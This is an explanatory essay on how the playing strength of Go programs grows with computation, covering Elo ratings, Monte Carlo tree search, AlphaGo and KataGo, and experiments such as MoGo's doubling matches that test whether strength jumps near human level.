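# How playing strength in Go grows with computation, and whether it jumps near human level

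## What is being asked when we ask for the shape of the curve?

People have been writing programs to play the board game Go since the 1960s, and for about four decades a good amateur could easily beat the best of them. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap on the full board. Within a few years, programs had surpassed every human player.

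A modern Go program usually plays better when it gets more computation, and plotting its strength against computation gives a curve. Each doubling of computation might add the same amount of strength, or a little less than the one before, or the curve might rise sharply near the level of the best humans. The shape matters to forecasters because anyone who extrapolates from weak programs to strong ones assumes that the curve has no unexpected change in between.

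### The game and its measures of strength

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to a connected block of enemy stones takes that block off the board. The game ends when both players pass or one resigns. Most programs use some variant of the Chinese rules, in which each side counts its stones and the empty points they surround. White also gets a fixed bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, to make up for Black moving first.

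Go involves no chance and no hidden information, so every position has a definite result under perfect play, in which both players always make the best move available. Nobody can compute that result on the full board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, estimates about 250 legal moves per turn and about 150 moves per game, or about 10^360 possible games. Its figures for chess give about 10^123.

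Playing strength shows only in results against other players. The Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns those results into numbers. The difference D between two ratings fixes the stronger player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player has odds of ten to one. A gap of 230 points gives a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−230/400)), or about 79%, which Silver and colleagues equate with roughly one amateur grade on the Go server KGS.

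Only the differences between ratings matter, so a rating can be compared only with others from the same pool of games. To place their programs on a human scale, Silver and colleagues anchored the ratings to the published rating of one professional, Fan Hui (2,908), and added his ten games against AlphaGo to a tournament among programs. AlphaGo's lead over other programs is therefore based on hundreds of games, but its strength relative to humans is estimated from only those ten, which also had different time limits.

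Go players mostly measure strength in grades. Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for a beginner down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. The amateur grades correspond to a more physical measure, the handicap. The weaker player takes Black and places several stones before White's first move, and the number of stones that makes the game even measures the gap between the players.

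Nick Wedd, who keeps a record of public matches between humans and programs, gives one way to convert between these units in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* on computer-go.info. He counts one amateur grade as one stone and one professional grade as a third of a stone, with a professional 9 dan equal to a notional amateur 9 dan. A handicap of n stones counts as n − ½, because Black moves first even without a handicap and the first stone only takes away White's komi. At the end of 1997, three student professionals each gave eleven stones to Handtalk, then the leading program, and two of them lost. Wedd treats all three as amateur 6 dans, and eleven stones below that is about 6 kyu.

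These conversions are rough. Wedd explicitly assumes that a stone means the same at every level. The size of a "four-stone" handicap also varies. Silver and colleagues let White keep the komi, which makes four stones worth three free moves instead of three and a half.

Go has a wide range of playing strength on any of these measures. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*, Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud estimate that about 40 players could be lined up so that each beats everyone further down at least 60% of the time, far more than for any other game that they know of.

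### How a program turns computation into moves

The Go programs of the 1980s and 1990s relied on handwritten rules and large collections of patterns. They lacked a quick and reasonably accurate way to tell who was ahead in an unfinished game, so searching deeper helped them little. According to Wedd, faster processors barely improved Go programs between about 2000 and 2006, while chess programs used the same processors to search further and further ahead.

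The way out was to let the game itself deliver the verdict. A playout is one simulated game: from the position in question the program plays quickly to the end, with random or nearly random moves for both sides, and notes who won. One playout is worth very little, but the share of wins over thousands of them gives a usable estimate. On its own this was not enough. An early program that ran playouts without building a tree was, as Couëtoux and colleagues recount, much weaker than the handwritten programs of its day. The breakthrough came in 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the results of earlier playouts to decide where the next one should start. The program keeps a tree of positions in memory and repeats a loop of four steps until its time runs out:

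1. Selection: starting from the current position, the search walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the highest score, until it comes to a move it has not tried.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Simulation: it runs a playout from the new position to the end of the game.
4. Backpropagation: it adds the result to the tallies of every position it passed on the way down.

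The score in the selection step has to balance two aims, looking harder at moves that have done well and checking moves that have had few trials. A classic version is

score = (wins / n) + √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts through the move and N the number through the position. Suppose a position has had 100 playouts. Move A won 36 of its 60, and move B won 5 of its 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88 and B scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the next playout goes to B in spite of its poorer record. If B goes on to lose, its average drops and the search returns to A. At the end the program commonly plays the move with the most playouts.

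More computation therefore makes the estimate for each move more precise and also grows the tree, so that the estimates rest on better replies by both sides. Couëtoux and colleagues regard the tree as more important, because repeating playouts from the same position soon stops helping.

AlphaGo kept the tree and added two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, in effect a guess at what a strong player would do. This narrows the search, because the program spends little time on improbable moves. The value network estimates who will win from a position, which makes the search shallower because the program doesn't have to reach the end of the game to evaluate a move. AlphaGo still ran playouts, and it averaged their results with the value network's estimate in equal parts. A single estimate from the value network was nearly as accurate as playouts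 with AlphaGo's strongest policy network, and it took one 15,000th of the computation.

Later programs dropped the playouts to the end. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, the open-source program that most Go players now train against, according to the engineer Eric Jang in Dwarkesh's interview *Eric Jang*. Its selection score is

score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

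where V is the average predicted result in the branch below the move, P the policy network's probability for it, n the number of earlier passes through the move, and N the total over all moves in the position. After 100 passes, an untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus of 4.4, and one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.011. The search comes to the unlikely move very late, if it comes to it at all. Wu still calls each pass a playout, though no game is played out in it. The usual unit of effort for neural programs is the visit, one pass of the search through the current position.

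### Playing computation and training computation

A Go program uses playing computation to choose its moves during a game. Neural networks added a second kind, training computation, which the program's makers use beforehand to fit the networks.

AlphaGo shows how much training and playing computation can differ. Its first policy network was trained for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), then for one more day on games against earlier versions of itself. The value network took another week on 50 GPUs. In the tournament, the finished program had about five seconds a move on a machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs. A distributed version, which differed only in its playing computation, spread the search over 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs and won 77% of its games against the single machine.

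Conversely, weeks of training can replace search during play. Pachi, a Monte Carlo program of about 2 dan, ran 100,000 simulations for every move. AlphaGo's policy network, after training on games against itself, beat Pachi in 85% of games without any search, playing moves according to its own probabilities.

Training a program by self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself, can take millions of games. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, report that AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games in about three days, with 1,600 simulations for each move. Fitting the network took further computation. KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on about 27 GPUs. Users of the finished network can still choose how much it searches, whether ten visits a move or ten thousand.

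The shape of the curve depends on the doubling gain, which is the number of Elo points a program gains when its computation doubles and everything else stays the same. Playing computation and training computation have separate doubling gains, which may differ in size and change in different ways. If the gain is constant, strength is log-linear in computation, but this is only one of several candidate formulas.

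Two programs with equal visits may use very different amounts of computation, because a visit takes more computation with a larger network. Silver and colleagues tested a larger policy network that averaged its output over eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, it won 69% of games against AlphaGo's usual policy network. Inside AlphaGo's search, it won 5%. Each evaluation took 55 milliseconds instead of 5, so the search presumably evaluated far fewer positions.

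Each curve also describes a particular method rather than Go itself, so two programs of nearly the same strength can have used very different amounts of computation. KataGo overtook the final version of Facebook's ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, while ELF had used about 74.

### Three things that "a sharp transition near human level" can mean

The claim that Go programs went through a sharp transition near human level may be about how playing strength grows with computation, about human players, or about how programs improved over calendar time.

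The claim about the curve is that the gain from each doubling of computation rises near human level. A program might gain 100 points per doubling while it plays like a weak amateur, 300 as it nears the champions, and 100 again once it is past them. Strictly speaking, only this is a sharp transition. A forecaster who had correctly measured the gain on weak programs would then underestimate the gain near human level. The way to test the claim is to run one program with many different amounts of computation, from below human level to above it, and change nothing else.

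The claim about human players is that they are close together in strength. Even if every doubling of computation adds the same amount of strength, the range from a decent amateur to the world champion can cover so few doublings that programs cross it quickly. By Wedd's conversion, an amateur 1 dan and a professional 9 dan are eight stones apart, and the whole range of professional grades spans less than three stones. The number of doublings needed to cross either range depends on how many Elo points separate one grade from the next and how many each doubling adds.

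The claim about progress over time is that the best program of one year was far stronger than the best of the year before. Wedd's graphs show this progress by plotting match results by date. But so much else changed between dates that the graphs can't show how much strength a program gains from doubling its computation. At one event in November 2014, the programs ran on two-core laptops. Less than a year later, AlphaGo played Fan Hui using 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. The causes Wedd lists for the progress include better programmers, faster chips, neural networks and corporate money.

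A program's strength can rise steadily with computation and still jump over time. Suppose a program's rating rises by exactly 100 points with every doubling of computation, across the whole range from 0 to 5,000. A 1-dan amateur is rated 2,000 and the world champion 3,000. For ten years the developers run the program on a desktop computer, which they replace every two years with one twice as fast. Those five doublings raise its rating from 1,500 to 2,000. Then a company buys the project and runs the same code on a cluster 1,024 times as fast. That adds ten doublings in one day, so the program goes from 1 dan to the champion's level overnight, gaining 1,000 points after gaining only 500 in the previous decade.

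Playing strength did leap in calendar time, and the human range is narrow, taking up ten of the curve's fifty doublings. But each doubling of computation added 100 points throughout, so a forecaster who knew that figure and the size of the cluster would have predicted the result exactly. A better method could also have replaced the cluster. KataGo needed roughly fifty times less training computation than ELF, which is equivalent to between five and six doublings with no new hardware.

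Conversely, a jump in the curve can be invisible in the dated record. Suppose the gain per doubling triples to 300 points inside the human range, just as money runs short and the developers slow from one doubling a year to one every three years. The program still gains 100 points a year, as it did before the range, so the dated record is a straight line.

### How a steady curve can look like a threshold

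A false threshold can appear even with one program, one method and careful testing, if the testers count only wins and losses. Suppose the program plays the same opponent repeatedly, and the testers ask how much more computation it needs to go from winning 10% of games to winning 90%. Its odds of winning must rise from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81, which corresponds to a gain of 400 × log₁₀ 81, or about 763 Elo points. If each doubling of computation adds 100 points, that takes 7.6 doublings, or about 200 times the computation. At 200 points per doubling, it takes 3.8 doublings, or about 14 times the computation.

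The table gives the whole course, with computation stated relative to the amount that makes the games even.

| Rating gap to the opponent | Expected win rate | Computation at 100 points per doubling | Computation at 200 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 1/256 | 1/16 |
| −400 | 9% | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| −200 | 24% | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| +200 | 76% | 4 | 2 |
| +400 | 91% | 16 | 4 |
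| +800 | 99% | 256 | 16 |

If each doubling of computation adds 100 Elo points, the next doubling raises a program's win rate by less than one percentage point when it starts 800 points below its opponent, but from 50% to 64% when it starts level. The gain in strength is the same in both cases. Someone who sees only the results would see the program lose almost every game for several doublings, then win a growing share, then win almost every game.

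That steep stretch falls at the opponent's level. If the program plays the world champion, it appears at the world champion's level, and if the program plays GNU Go, an older program of about 5 kyu, it appears at about 5 kyu. Since the public mostly hears about matches with champions, the steep part of the win-rate curve will tend to appear at the top of the human range, whatever the shape of the underlying curve.

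Converting win rates back into Elo points removes the illusion, provided both sides win a fair number of games. Near 0% or 100%, the conversion becomes very sensitive to single games. The single-machine AlphaGo won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. Against a single opponent, that record would imply a gap of about 1,080 points, and one more loss would have cut it to about 960. Silver and colleagues also made the test harder by giving the other programs four handicap stones. AlphaGo then won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen, which is enough to estimate a gap with some confidence, but it still won 99% against Pachi.

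## What shapes could the curve have, and what would cause each?

Most expectations about the curve fit one of four shapes. In the formulas below, R is the Elo rating, C is the computation as a multiple of a starting amount, and n = log₂(C) is the number of doublings from that amount. The other letters are constants.

| Shape | Formula | Doubling gain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
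| Log-linear | R = a + b log₂(C) | b everywhere | Gains that keep rising or falling by more than the margin of error |
| Concave | R = a + b(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), with r between 0 and 1 | b at first, then r times the previous gain | Gains as large after many doublings as at the start |
| S-shaped | R = L + (H − L)/(1 + e^(−(n − m)/w)) | Small near random play (L), largest at n = m, small near perfect play (H) | Full-sized gains right next to random or perfect play |
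| Step or kink | R = a + bn up to a threshold t; beyond it, add J (step) or c(n − t) (kink) | One very large gain at t, or larger gains from t onwards | Equal gains below, at and above every candidate threshold |

In these terms, a sharp transition near human level is a pair of kinks, one up and one down.

The four shapes are hard to tell apart over a short stretch of the curve. Suppose the gain from doubling the computation starts at 100 rating points and shrinks by 5% with each doubling. After four doublings the gain is 81 points, and a program with twice its opponent's computation wins 61.5% of their games instead of 64%. Testers would need about 3,000 games at each end of the stretch to be reasonably sure of that difference. The upper half of an S is concave, so an experiment that starts with fairly strong programs can't distinguish an S from a curve that is concave throughout.

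### Why each doubling might add the same amount

The usual argument for a log-linear curve starts from the size of the search tree. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves per turn. Looking four moves ahead takes 10⁴ evaluations, and six moves takes 10⁶. Each extra move of depth multiplies the computation by ten, which is 3.3 doublings. If it also adds a fixed amount of strength, say 200 Elo points, the program gains about 60 points per doubling. This is within the range of 30 to 60 points that *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives for chess.

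By the same logic, a program that spends less effort on bad moves has a steeper curve. If it seriously considers only four moves per turn, searching one move deeper takes two doublings of computation, so the program gains 100 points per doubling.

The argument's weak premise is that each extra move of depth adds the same playing strength, when the tenth may not add as much as the third. Nelson (2016), in *How difficult is the GVG-AI competition?*, treats the argument as only a heuristic and notes that experiments had found steady gains in Hex but a plateau in Go.

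*Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reported that each doubling of computation added less strength in Go as the search grew. This contradicted a view current that year, that each doubling of resources generally adds about the same amount of ability. Chess programs had followed such a curve for decades, and some people argued that Monte Carlo tree search had now put Go on the same curve, with a roughly constant gain per doubling in Elo points or in kyu and dan grades.

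Log-linear growth in Elo has an equivalent that sounds much less modest. The Elo system rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ, the player's strength, and predicts

expected score of A against B = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B)

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe this as a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and a single draw decides the game. The Elo rating is the logarithm of strength, R = 400 log₁₀(γ). It follows, as Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, that if the rating rises with the logarithm of some resource, strength rises as a power of that resource. For a doubling gain of b:

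γ = 10^(R/400) = 10^(a/400) × 10^(b log₂(C)/400) = constant × C^(b/120.4)

The last step uses the fact that 10^(log₂ C) equals C^3.322, and 400/3.322 is 120.4.

At a gain of about 120 points per doubling of computation, the exponent is 1 and strength is proportional to computation. A version with twice the computation is then twice as strong as its opponent and wins two games in three. At 60 points per doubling, the exponent is about a half and the doubled version wins 59% of games. At 200 points, the exponent is about 1.7 and it wins 76%.

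A toy game shows how an exponent of 1 could arise. In Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, each player in this game draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the highest of the 300 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two times in three. Real play might resemble this if more computation let a player consider more candidate plans and the better plan decided the game. Programs playing Hex, in which each side tries to connect its two edges of the board, won close to two-thirds of their games when they had twice their opponent's computation, but Jones treats the match as a coincidence until other games show it too.

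### Why the gain might shrink

More playouts remove the random error that comes from a small sample. They can't remove an error that all the playouts share.

Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, tested leading programs of 2012 and 2013 on positions built around such errors. In fifteen positions on a small 9-by-9 board, White has two groups of stones that a low-dan amateur could easily keep alive, and keeping both wins the game. The moves in playouts are much clumsier, and one group often dies. If each survives in 60% of playouts, both survive in only 36%, so Black appears to be ahead. Running more playouts only brings the program's estimate closer to 36%. The program Fuego, run with up to 128,000 playouts, always estimated Black's chances at above 30% in all fifteen positions, although the correct figure was zero.

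Tree search can sometimes correct the playouts' errors. When Huang and Müller made one group completely secure, so that only a single fight remained, several programs could often read it out. With two fights, the combined sequence was too long for the tree search, and the programs again relied on the playouts to evaluate the position.

More search can even make a program play worse. Bourki and colleagues gave the program MoGo a position with a capturing race, in which each player tries to capture a block of the other's stones first. Black had already won the race and should have played elsewhere. MoGo always played elsewhere with 1,000 simulations per move, but only 58% of the time with 30,000. They concluded that the main limitation of Monte Carlo tree search is "clearly the bias".

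With unlimited time, the tree would grow deep enough to correct such errors, but this can take absurdly long. Coquelin and Munos, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007), analysed the classic selection score, in which the bonus for a neglected move grows very slowly. If the best line of play starts with several moves that look bad, the search has to wait for the bonus to grow large enough at each of them. In the worst case, the time needed is a tower of exponentials, e^(e^(e^…)), with nearly one level for each move of depth. Ordinary Go positions are not the worst case, but the result means that a guarantee of eventually finding the best move is little guide to how well a program will play with a realistic computing budget.

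The other limit is perfect play. Edward Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, shows how to estimate how far a chess player is from it. A player who errs on 1% of moves, in games of fifty moves a side, plays at least half of all games without an error. Against a perfect opponent, those error-free games split evenly, so the player scores at least 25% overall and is at most about 200 points below perfection. In Go, with about 75 moves a side and independent errors, the same error rate gives a gap of at most about 205 points.

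This reasoning gives a very loose bound for weaker players. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of playing a flawless game could still be about 2,500 points below perfect play. But the bound is finite for anyone with any chance of a flawless game, even a player who moves at random. This counts against Fogelson and colleagues' suggestion that, in a game without draws, a player's strength might rise without limit against a fixed opponent.

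Random play below and perfect play above give the curve its S shape, but they don't determine where it bends. It could slow down from the middle onwards, as in the smooth formula in the table. It could also rise in a straight line and stop abruptly at the ceiling. Neumann and Gros found something close to the abrupt version in the small games Connect Four and Pentago. The follow-up, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), reports power laws in Oware and Checkers too, over at least part of the range. So a ceiling alone is no reason to expect gains to shrink at human level, unless humans already play almost perfectly.

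### Do diminishing returns stop progress?

In an earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten observed that the best chess programs had improved by a nearly constant number of Elo points per year for more than thirty years, while computing capacity and the efficiency of algorithms grew exponentially. He read this as diminishing returns and suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, in which case machines that design their successors would improve only slightly faster than linearly.

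Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues against a stronger version of this pessimism, which holds that most important problems need steeply more computation as they get larger. On this view, the best machine can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, so it earns only slightly greater rewards and its arrival changes little.

Branwen disputes almost every step. The theorems about difficulty mostly concern exact solutions in the worst case, and Go programs beat all humans without solving the game. They also ignore constant factors, though better code and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster. The owner of a program can buy thousands or millions of times more computation. And a slight edge on each move can add up to near-certain victory. Branwen's example is the chess program Komodo, whose 2016 rating of 3,358 gives it an expected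 score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2,882. Its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%.

The argument about small edges holds for any curve, but the argument about buying more computation depends on the curve's shape. A million times more computation is about twenty doublings. On a log-linear curve with 60 points per doubling, that adds 1,200 points. If the gain starts at 60 and shrinks by a tenth with each doubling, twenty doublings add 527 points, and no amount of computation can add more than 600. A program on the second curve needs a better method to get past that limit. Branwen's reply allows for that too, because a limit on one algorithm is rarely a limit on the problem. Go programs were in roughly this position before Monte Carlo tree search.

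### Why might there be a threshold at human level?

Some skills in Go help only once a player reads far enough ahead. In a ladder, one side chases a block of stones in a zigzag across the board, and a single stone dozens of moves away can decide whether the block escapes. A program that reads half of the ladder is no better off than one that reads none of it. A commenter on the essay *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, who claims to be very good at both chess and Go, thinks much of Go works this way. Capturing the queen for nothing in chess is almost always good, but a few misplaced stones in Go can lose a player a quarter of the board forty turns later, so counting territory five turns ahead is nearly useless. If professional strength consists largely of deep reading, a program might gain little until it reads as deeply as professionals do, and then gain a lot at once.

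Skills that appear suddenly at a certain search depth would make the curve jump only if many of them appeared at the same depth. Ladders vary in length, and fights and endgames need different depths again. Suppose strength consists of 100 skills worth 30 points each, and a program gains each skill all at once when it searches deep enough. If the thresholds are spread evenly over 30 doublings of computation, the program gains 100 points per doubling and the curve looks almost straight. Jones looked for spikes in Hex, which might have indicated that a program had reached some key insight, and found none, but warned that this could be due to Hex's simple rules.

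Learning from human games could cause a kink in the curve at human level. AlphaGo's first policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, which let it learn in weeks from knowledge people had built up over centuries. A program that only imitates people has little left to gain once it plays as well as they do. The gain from training computation could therefore be large below human level and drop sharply there. This would slow progress at human level rather than cause a jump past it. Programs that learn entirely from self-play shouldn't show this kink.

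Humans may also be near the steep middle of an S-shaped curve because of how they choose games. Nelson reports a proposal by Togelius and Schmidhuber that good games are ones players learn at a moderate pace. A commenter on Grace's post similarly suggests that people may pick competitive games in which training makes a large difference. If so, human players of popular games would be far from both random and perfect play.

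The middle of an S is wide, though. If random and perfect play are 5,000 points apart and w in the table's formula is five doublings, the gain peaks at 250 points per doubling and stays above half of that for more than 17 doublings, which is about a 200,000-fold increase in computation. A forecaster who had measured only very weak programs would underestimate the later gains, but there would be no sudden change at champion level.

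The best argument against a threshold near human level is that the rules of Go determine what random play and perfect play are, but don't single out human skill. The world champion's strength depends on human memory, how many children take lessons and how long people have studied the game, and none of these affects how a program's search works. Human players also span every grade from beginner to champion, so human level isn't a single point.

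Other games offer some indirect support. Grace notes that chess programs took about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Garry Kasparov, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* describes "rather gradual improvement across the range of human abilities" in the five cases it covers. But these records track progress over calendar time rather than computation. Grace also counted Go among the gradual cases in January 2015, nine months before AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

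Branwen suggests why people might see a jump where the curve has none. Observers can't tell one very bad program from another, so they notice no progress until programs enter the range of human skill. Then they can suddenly judge every improvement, and a few more small ones take the programs above that range.

### Linear or explosive?

Some of Felten's readers objected that his straight line for chess was really exponential growth, because each extra Elo point represents a larger improvement in quality than the last. Felten replied by describing a second rating, ExpElo, which is the exponential of the Elo rating and equivalent to Bradley-Terry strength. In suitable units, players with Elo ratings of 2,000, 2,400 and 2,800 would have ExpElo ratings of 1, 10 and 100. Differences in Elo and ratios of ExpElo give the same predicted results, but a program that gains 50 Elo points every year follows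 a straight line on an Elo graph and an exponential curve on an ExpElo graph.

Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides human players into classes 200 points wide. These facts show that Elo suits the way people compare players, but they are a fairly weak reason to call it the true measure of skill. Fogelson and colleagues say the choice of measure depends on what the user wants from the program. If the user only wants to beat the world chess champion, a cheap smartphone is enough, and a supercomputer adds almost nothing to the win rate. But the supercomputer's lead in Bradley-Terry strength can keep growing for as long as the curve keeps rising.

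Whether a program's returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure its strength. On a log-linear curve, each additional unit of computation adds fewer Elo points than the one before. When the same results are converted to Bradley-Terry strength, returns diminish only if each doubling of computation adds fewer than 120 Elo points, and they increase if it adds more.

One way to test for a threshold without choosing a scale for strength is to play each version of a program against the version with half its computation. If the version with more computation wins 64% of games at weak amateur level, 85% at professional level and 64% again above that, there is a sharp transition near professional level.

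### One curve for each algorithm

A plateau can come from the algorithm rather than the game, as Nelson's experiment shows. He ran a plain Monte Carlo tree search on 62 simple video games, doubling its budget from 1 to 1,024 iterations per move. The win rate levelled off at about 26% after 256 iterations. One possible cause is that the playouts stopped after ten moves, so no number of them could reveal a reward further away. In that case, a programmer could remove the plateau by changing that limit, without any extra computation.

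Huang and Müller also tested programs on positions with seki, in which opposing groups share empty points that neither side can safely fill. The program Aya scored 27 out of 33 with 1,000 playouts and 32 with 128,000, while most of the other programs improved only slightly. They concluded that programs of similar overall strength can differ widely in how they respond to more search.

A graph of the best program of each year therefore switches from one algorithm's curve to another's. Suppose an old method starts at 1,500 points and gains 50 per doubling of computation, while a new one starts at 1,000 and gains 100. The new method overtakes the old one after ten doublings, at a rating of 2,000. On a graph of only the best program, the gain per doubling rises there from 50 points to 100. Both methods are log-linear throughout, but if 2,000 happens to be the level of a good amateur, the change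 looks like a threshold in human skill.

In Jones's Hex experiments, playing strength leveled off in each training run, but the best results across all the runs rose in a nearly straight line until they reached perfect play.

Thompson and colleagues fitted a single line to 104 results for Go programs since 1990 and found that strength rose by 246 Elo points for every tenfold increase in computation, or about 74 per doubling. Computation explained 49% of the variation in strength, compared with 88% for chess, and a program's strength was typically about 400 points above or below the line. The fit combines handwritten programs, Monte Carlo programs and neural networks, so the slope includes the improvement from switching methods and may not match the gain per doubling for any one method.

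## Did diminishing returns stop the Monte Carlo programs below human level?

The Go programs of the 1990s gained little from faster machines, because their handwritten knowledge was no better when they applied it faster. GNU Go had the same problem for years. It has a level setting that controls how much work it does on each move, and in February 2008 the programmer Don Dailey tested two of the levels against MoGo. MoGo did slightly worse against level 8 than against level 10, so GNU Go seemed to play better with less work. Another user in the discussion, which was forwarded to GNU Go's developers in *Is Rémi correct?* (McIntyre, 2008), also remembered level 8 being the best in older versions, with 9 a little worse and 10 worse again. Levels above 10 did seem to help, but they took far more time.

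*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) traces progress in that period through the Ing Challenge, in which the year's best program played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The programs gained a little under one stone a year on average, but progress was uneven. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year and didn't change during another three.

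### Sampling without a tree

Bernd Brügmann proposed choosing Go moves by random playouts in 1993, and Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter revived the idea in 2003. On the small 9-by-9 board, Bouzy's sampling program Olga, which contained little knowledge of Go, soon played better than his earlier program Indigo, which contained a great deal. Go programmers now had a method that could use any amount of computation. In 2006, Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues measured how much stronger it played with more computation in *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go*.

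Their program played random games from the current position, averaged the final scores that followed each possible first move, and chose the move with the best average. It had no search tree. With up to 128 processors, it could play 2.56 million random games per move, 256 times the number that Bouzy and Helmstetter had recommended as a practical compromise. Each version played 200 games on the 9-by-9 board against a version that used a quarter as many random games per move, from 40,000 against 10,000 up to 2.56 million against 640,000.

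The side with four times as many samples won less often as the sample counts grew. In the two improved versions of the program, its win rate at the largest counts was around 55%, which is a gain of 35 Elo points for two doublings, or about 17 per doubling. A match of 200 games has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the last fourfold increase may not have made the program any stronger.

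Much of this happens because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many games. Suppose the final scores of random games vary by about 20 points around their mean and the program divides its games evenly among 80 moves. With 10,000 games, its estimate for each move is off by about 1.8 points, and with 2.56 million, by about 0.1. By the program's own best estimates, a random early move lost about two points compared with the best one. Random error could therefore easily hide a bad move at 10,000 games, but there was hardly any left to remove at 2.56 million.

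The difference between a move that does well in random games and a good move remained. One improved version made captures much more likely in its random games, giving them half the total probability whenever one was available. It beat the basic version at every sample size Yoshimoto and colleagues tried, from 10,000 to 640,000, and its advantage didn't shrink. They concluded that faster hardware could not keep improving such programs, and suggested improving the playouts or combining them with search.

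### The volunteers' study

Monte Carlo tree search was that combination, and its early results were much better. In 2008, Dailey and a group of volunteers measured how its strength on the 9-by-9 board grew with computation. They ran a large tournament connected with the Computer Go Server, where programs play each other online. It included many versions of MoGo, then one of the best programs, and of the weaker program FatMan, each with twice the playouts of the version below. GNU Go had a fixed rating of 1,800. FatMan needed 1,024 playouts to match MoGo with 64.

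Accounts differ on how far the study went. Bourki and colleagues say it stopped at 524,288 simulations. In the forum thread *Computer are strong?!*, topazg worked through the ratings and listed them up to about 4.2 million simulations, while another user gave 8,388,608 for MoGo. The two may have looked at the table at different times, but they agree on its concave shape, which the average gains below also show. The last column comes from a separate test in which Dailey matched MoGo against GNU Go alone, with up to 500 games per version.

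| MoGo's playouts per move | Gain per doubling in the study | Gain per doubling against GNU Go only |
|---|---|---|
| 128 to 2,048 | 266 | 203 |
| 2,048 to 65,536 | 144 | 101 |
| 65,536 to about 4.2 million | 82 | not tested |

MoGo still gained 82 Elo points per doubling over the last stretch, so its gains were shrinking but had not stopped. The games were played on a 9 by 9 board, where the limit of perfect play is much closer than on 19 by 19, so the slowdown could have come from either that limit or the method.

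### Bourki and colleagues' matches on both boards

We can tell the two causes apart on the full-sized board, because nobody believed that programs were near perfect play there. Bourki and colleagues doubted that each doubling of computation adds about the same amount of strength. They therefore also doubted that a large cluster would be far stronger than humans in any game where a single computer had reached beginner level. They played MoGo with 2N simulations per move against MoGo with N, and the gains below are calculated from their win rates.

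| N | Win rate of 2N on 19×19 | Doubling gain | Win rate of 2N on 9×9 | Doubling gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 392 | 71.1% | 156 |
| 4,000 | 84.5% | 295 | 68.7% | 137 |
| 16,000 | 80.2% | 243 | 66.5% | 119 |
| 256,000 | 58.5% | 60 | 61.0% | 78 |

On 9 by 9, the gain fell steadily, by about ten points with each doubling. On 19 by 19, it fell from 243 points to 60, starting more than twice as high as on 9 by 9 and ending lower. The margin of error on the final figure is about plus or minus 12 points, far too small to explain the drop.

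A forecaster who had measured only the first row and assumed a log-linear curve would have greatly overestimated the improvement from 1,000 simulations to 256,000. That increase takes eight doublings, which at 392 points each would add about 3,100 points, while interpolating the missing rows gives about 2,000. A sharp transition near human level would have made the forecast too low instead. If MoGo was at all comparable to Pachi, which was about 2 dan with 100,000 simulations per move, its gain per doubling was falling fast while it was still at amateur level. The matches can't show what would have happened to the gain at professional level, since no Monte Carlo program got there on the full board.

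The same team tested their program for Havannah, a board game in which players try to form rings or connect edges and corners. With simple, fast simulations, the program won 68.6% of games when it ran 100 simulations against 50, and 54.9% when it ran 20,000 against 10,000. With slower simulations, which made the program stronger in practice, it won 63.3% at 100 against 50 and 52% at 10,000 against 5,000. The 52% result is worth about 14 Elo points, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. As in the 2006 sampling experiment, the better version's strength levelled off at a lower number of simulations.

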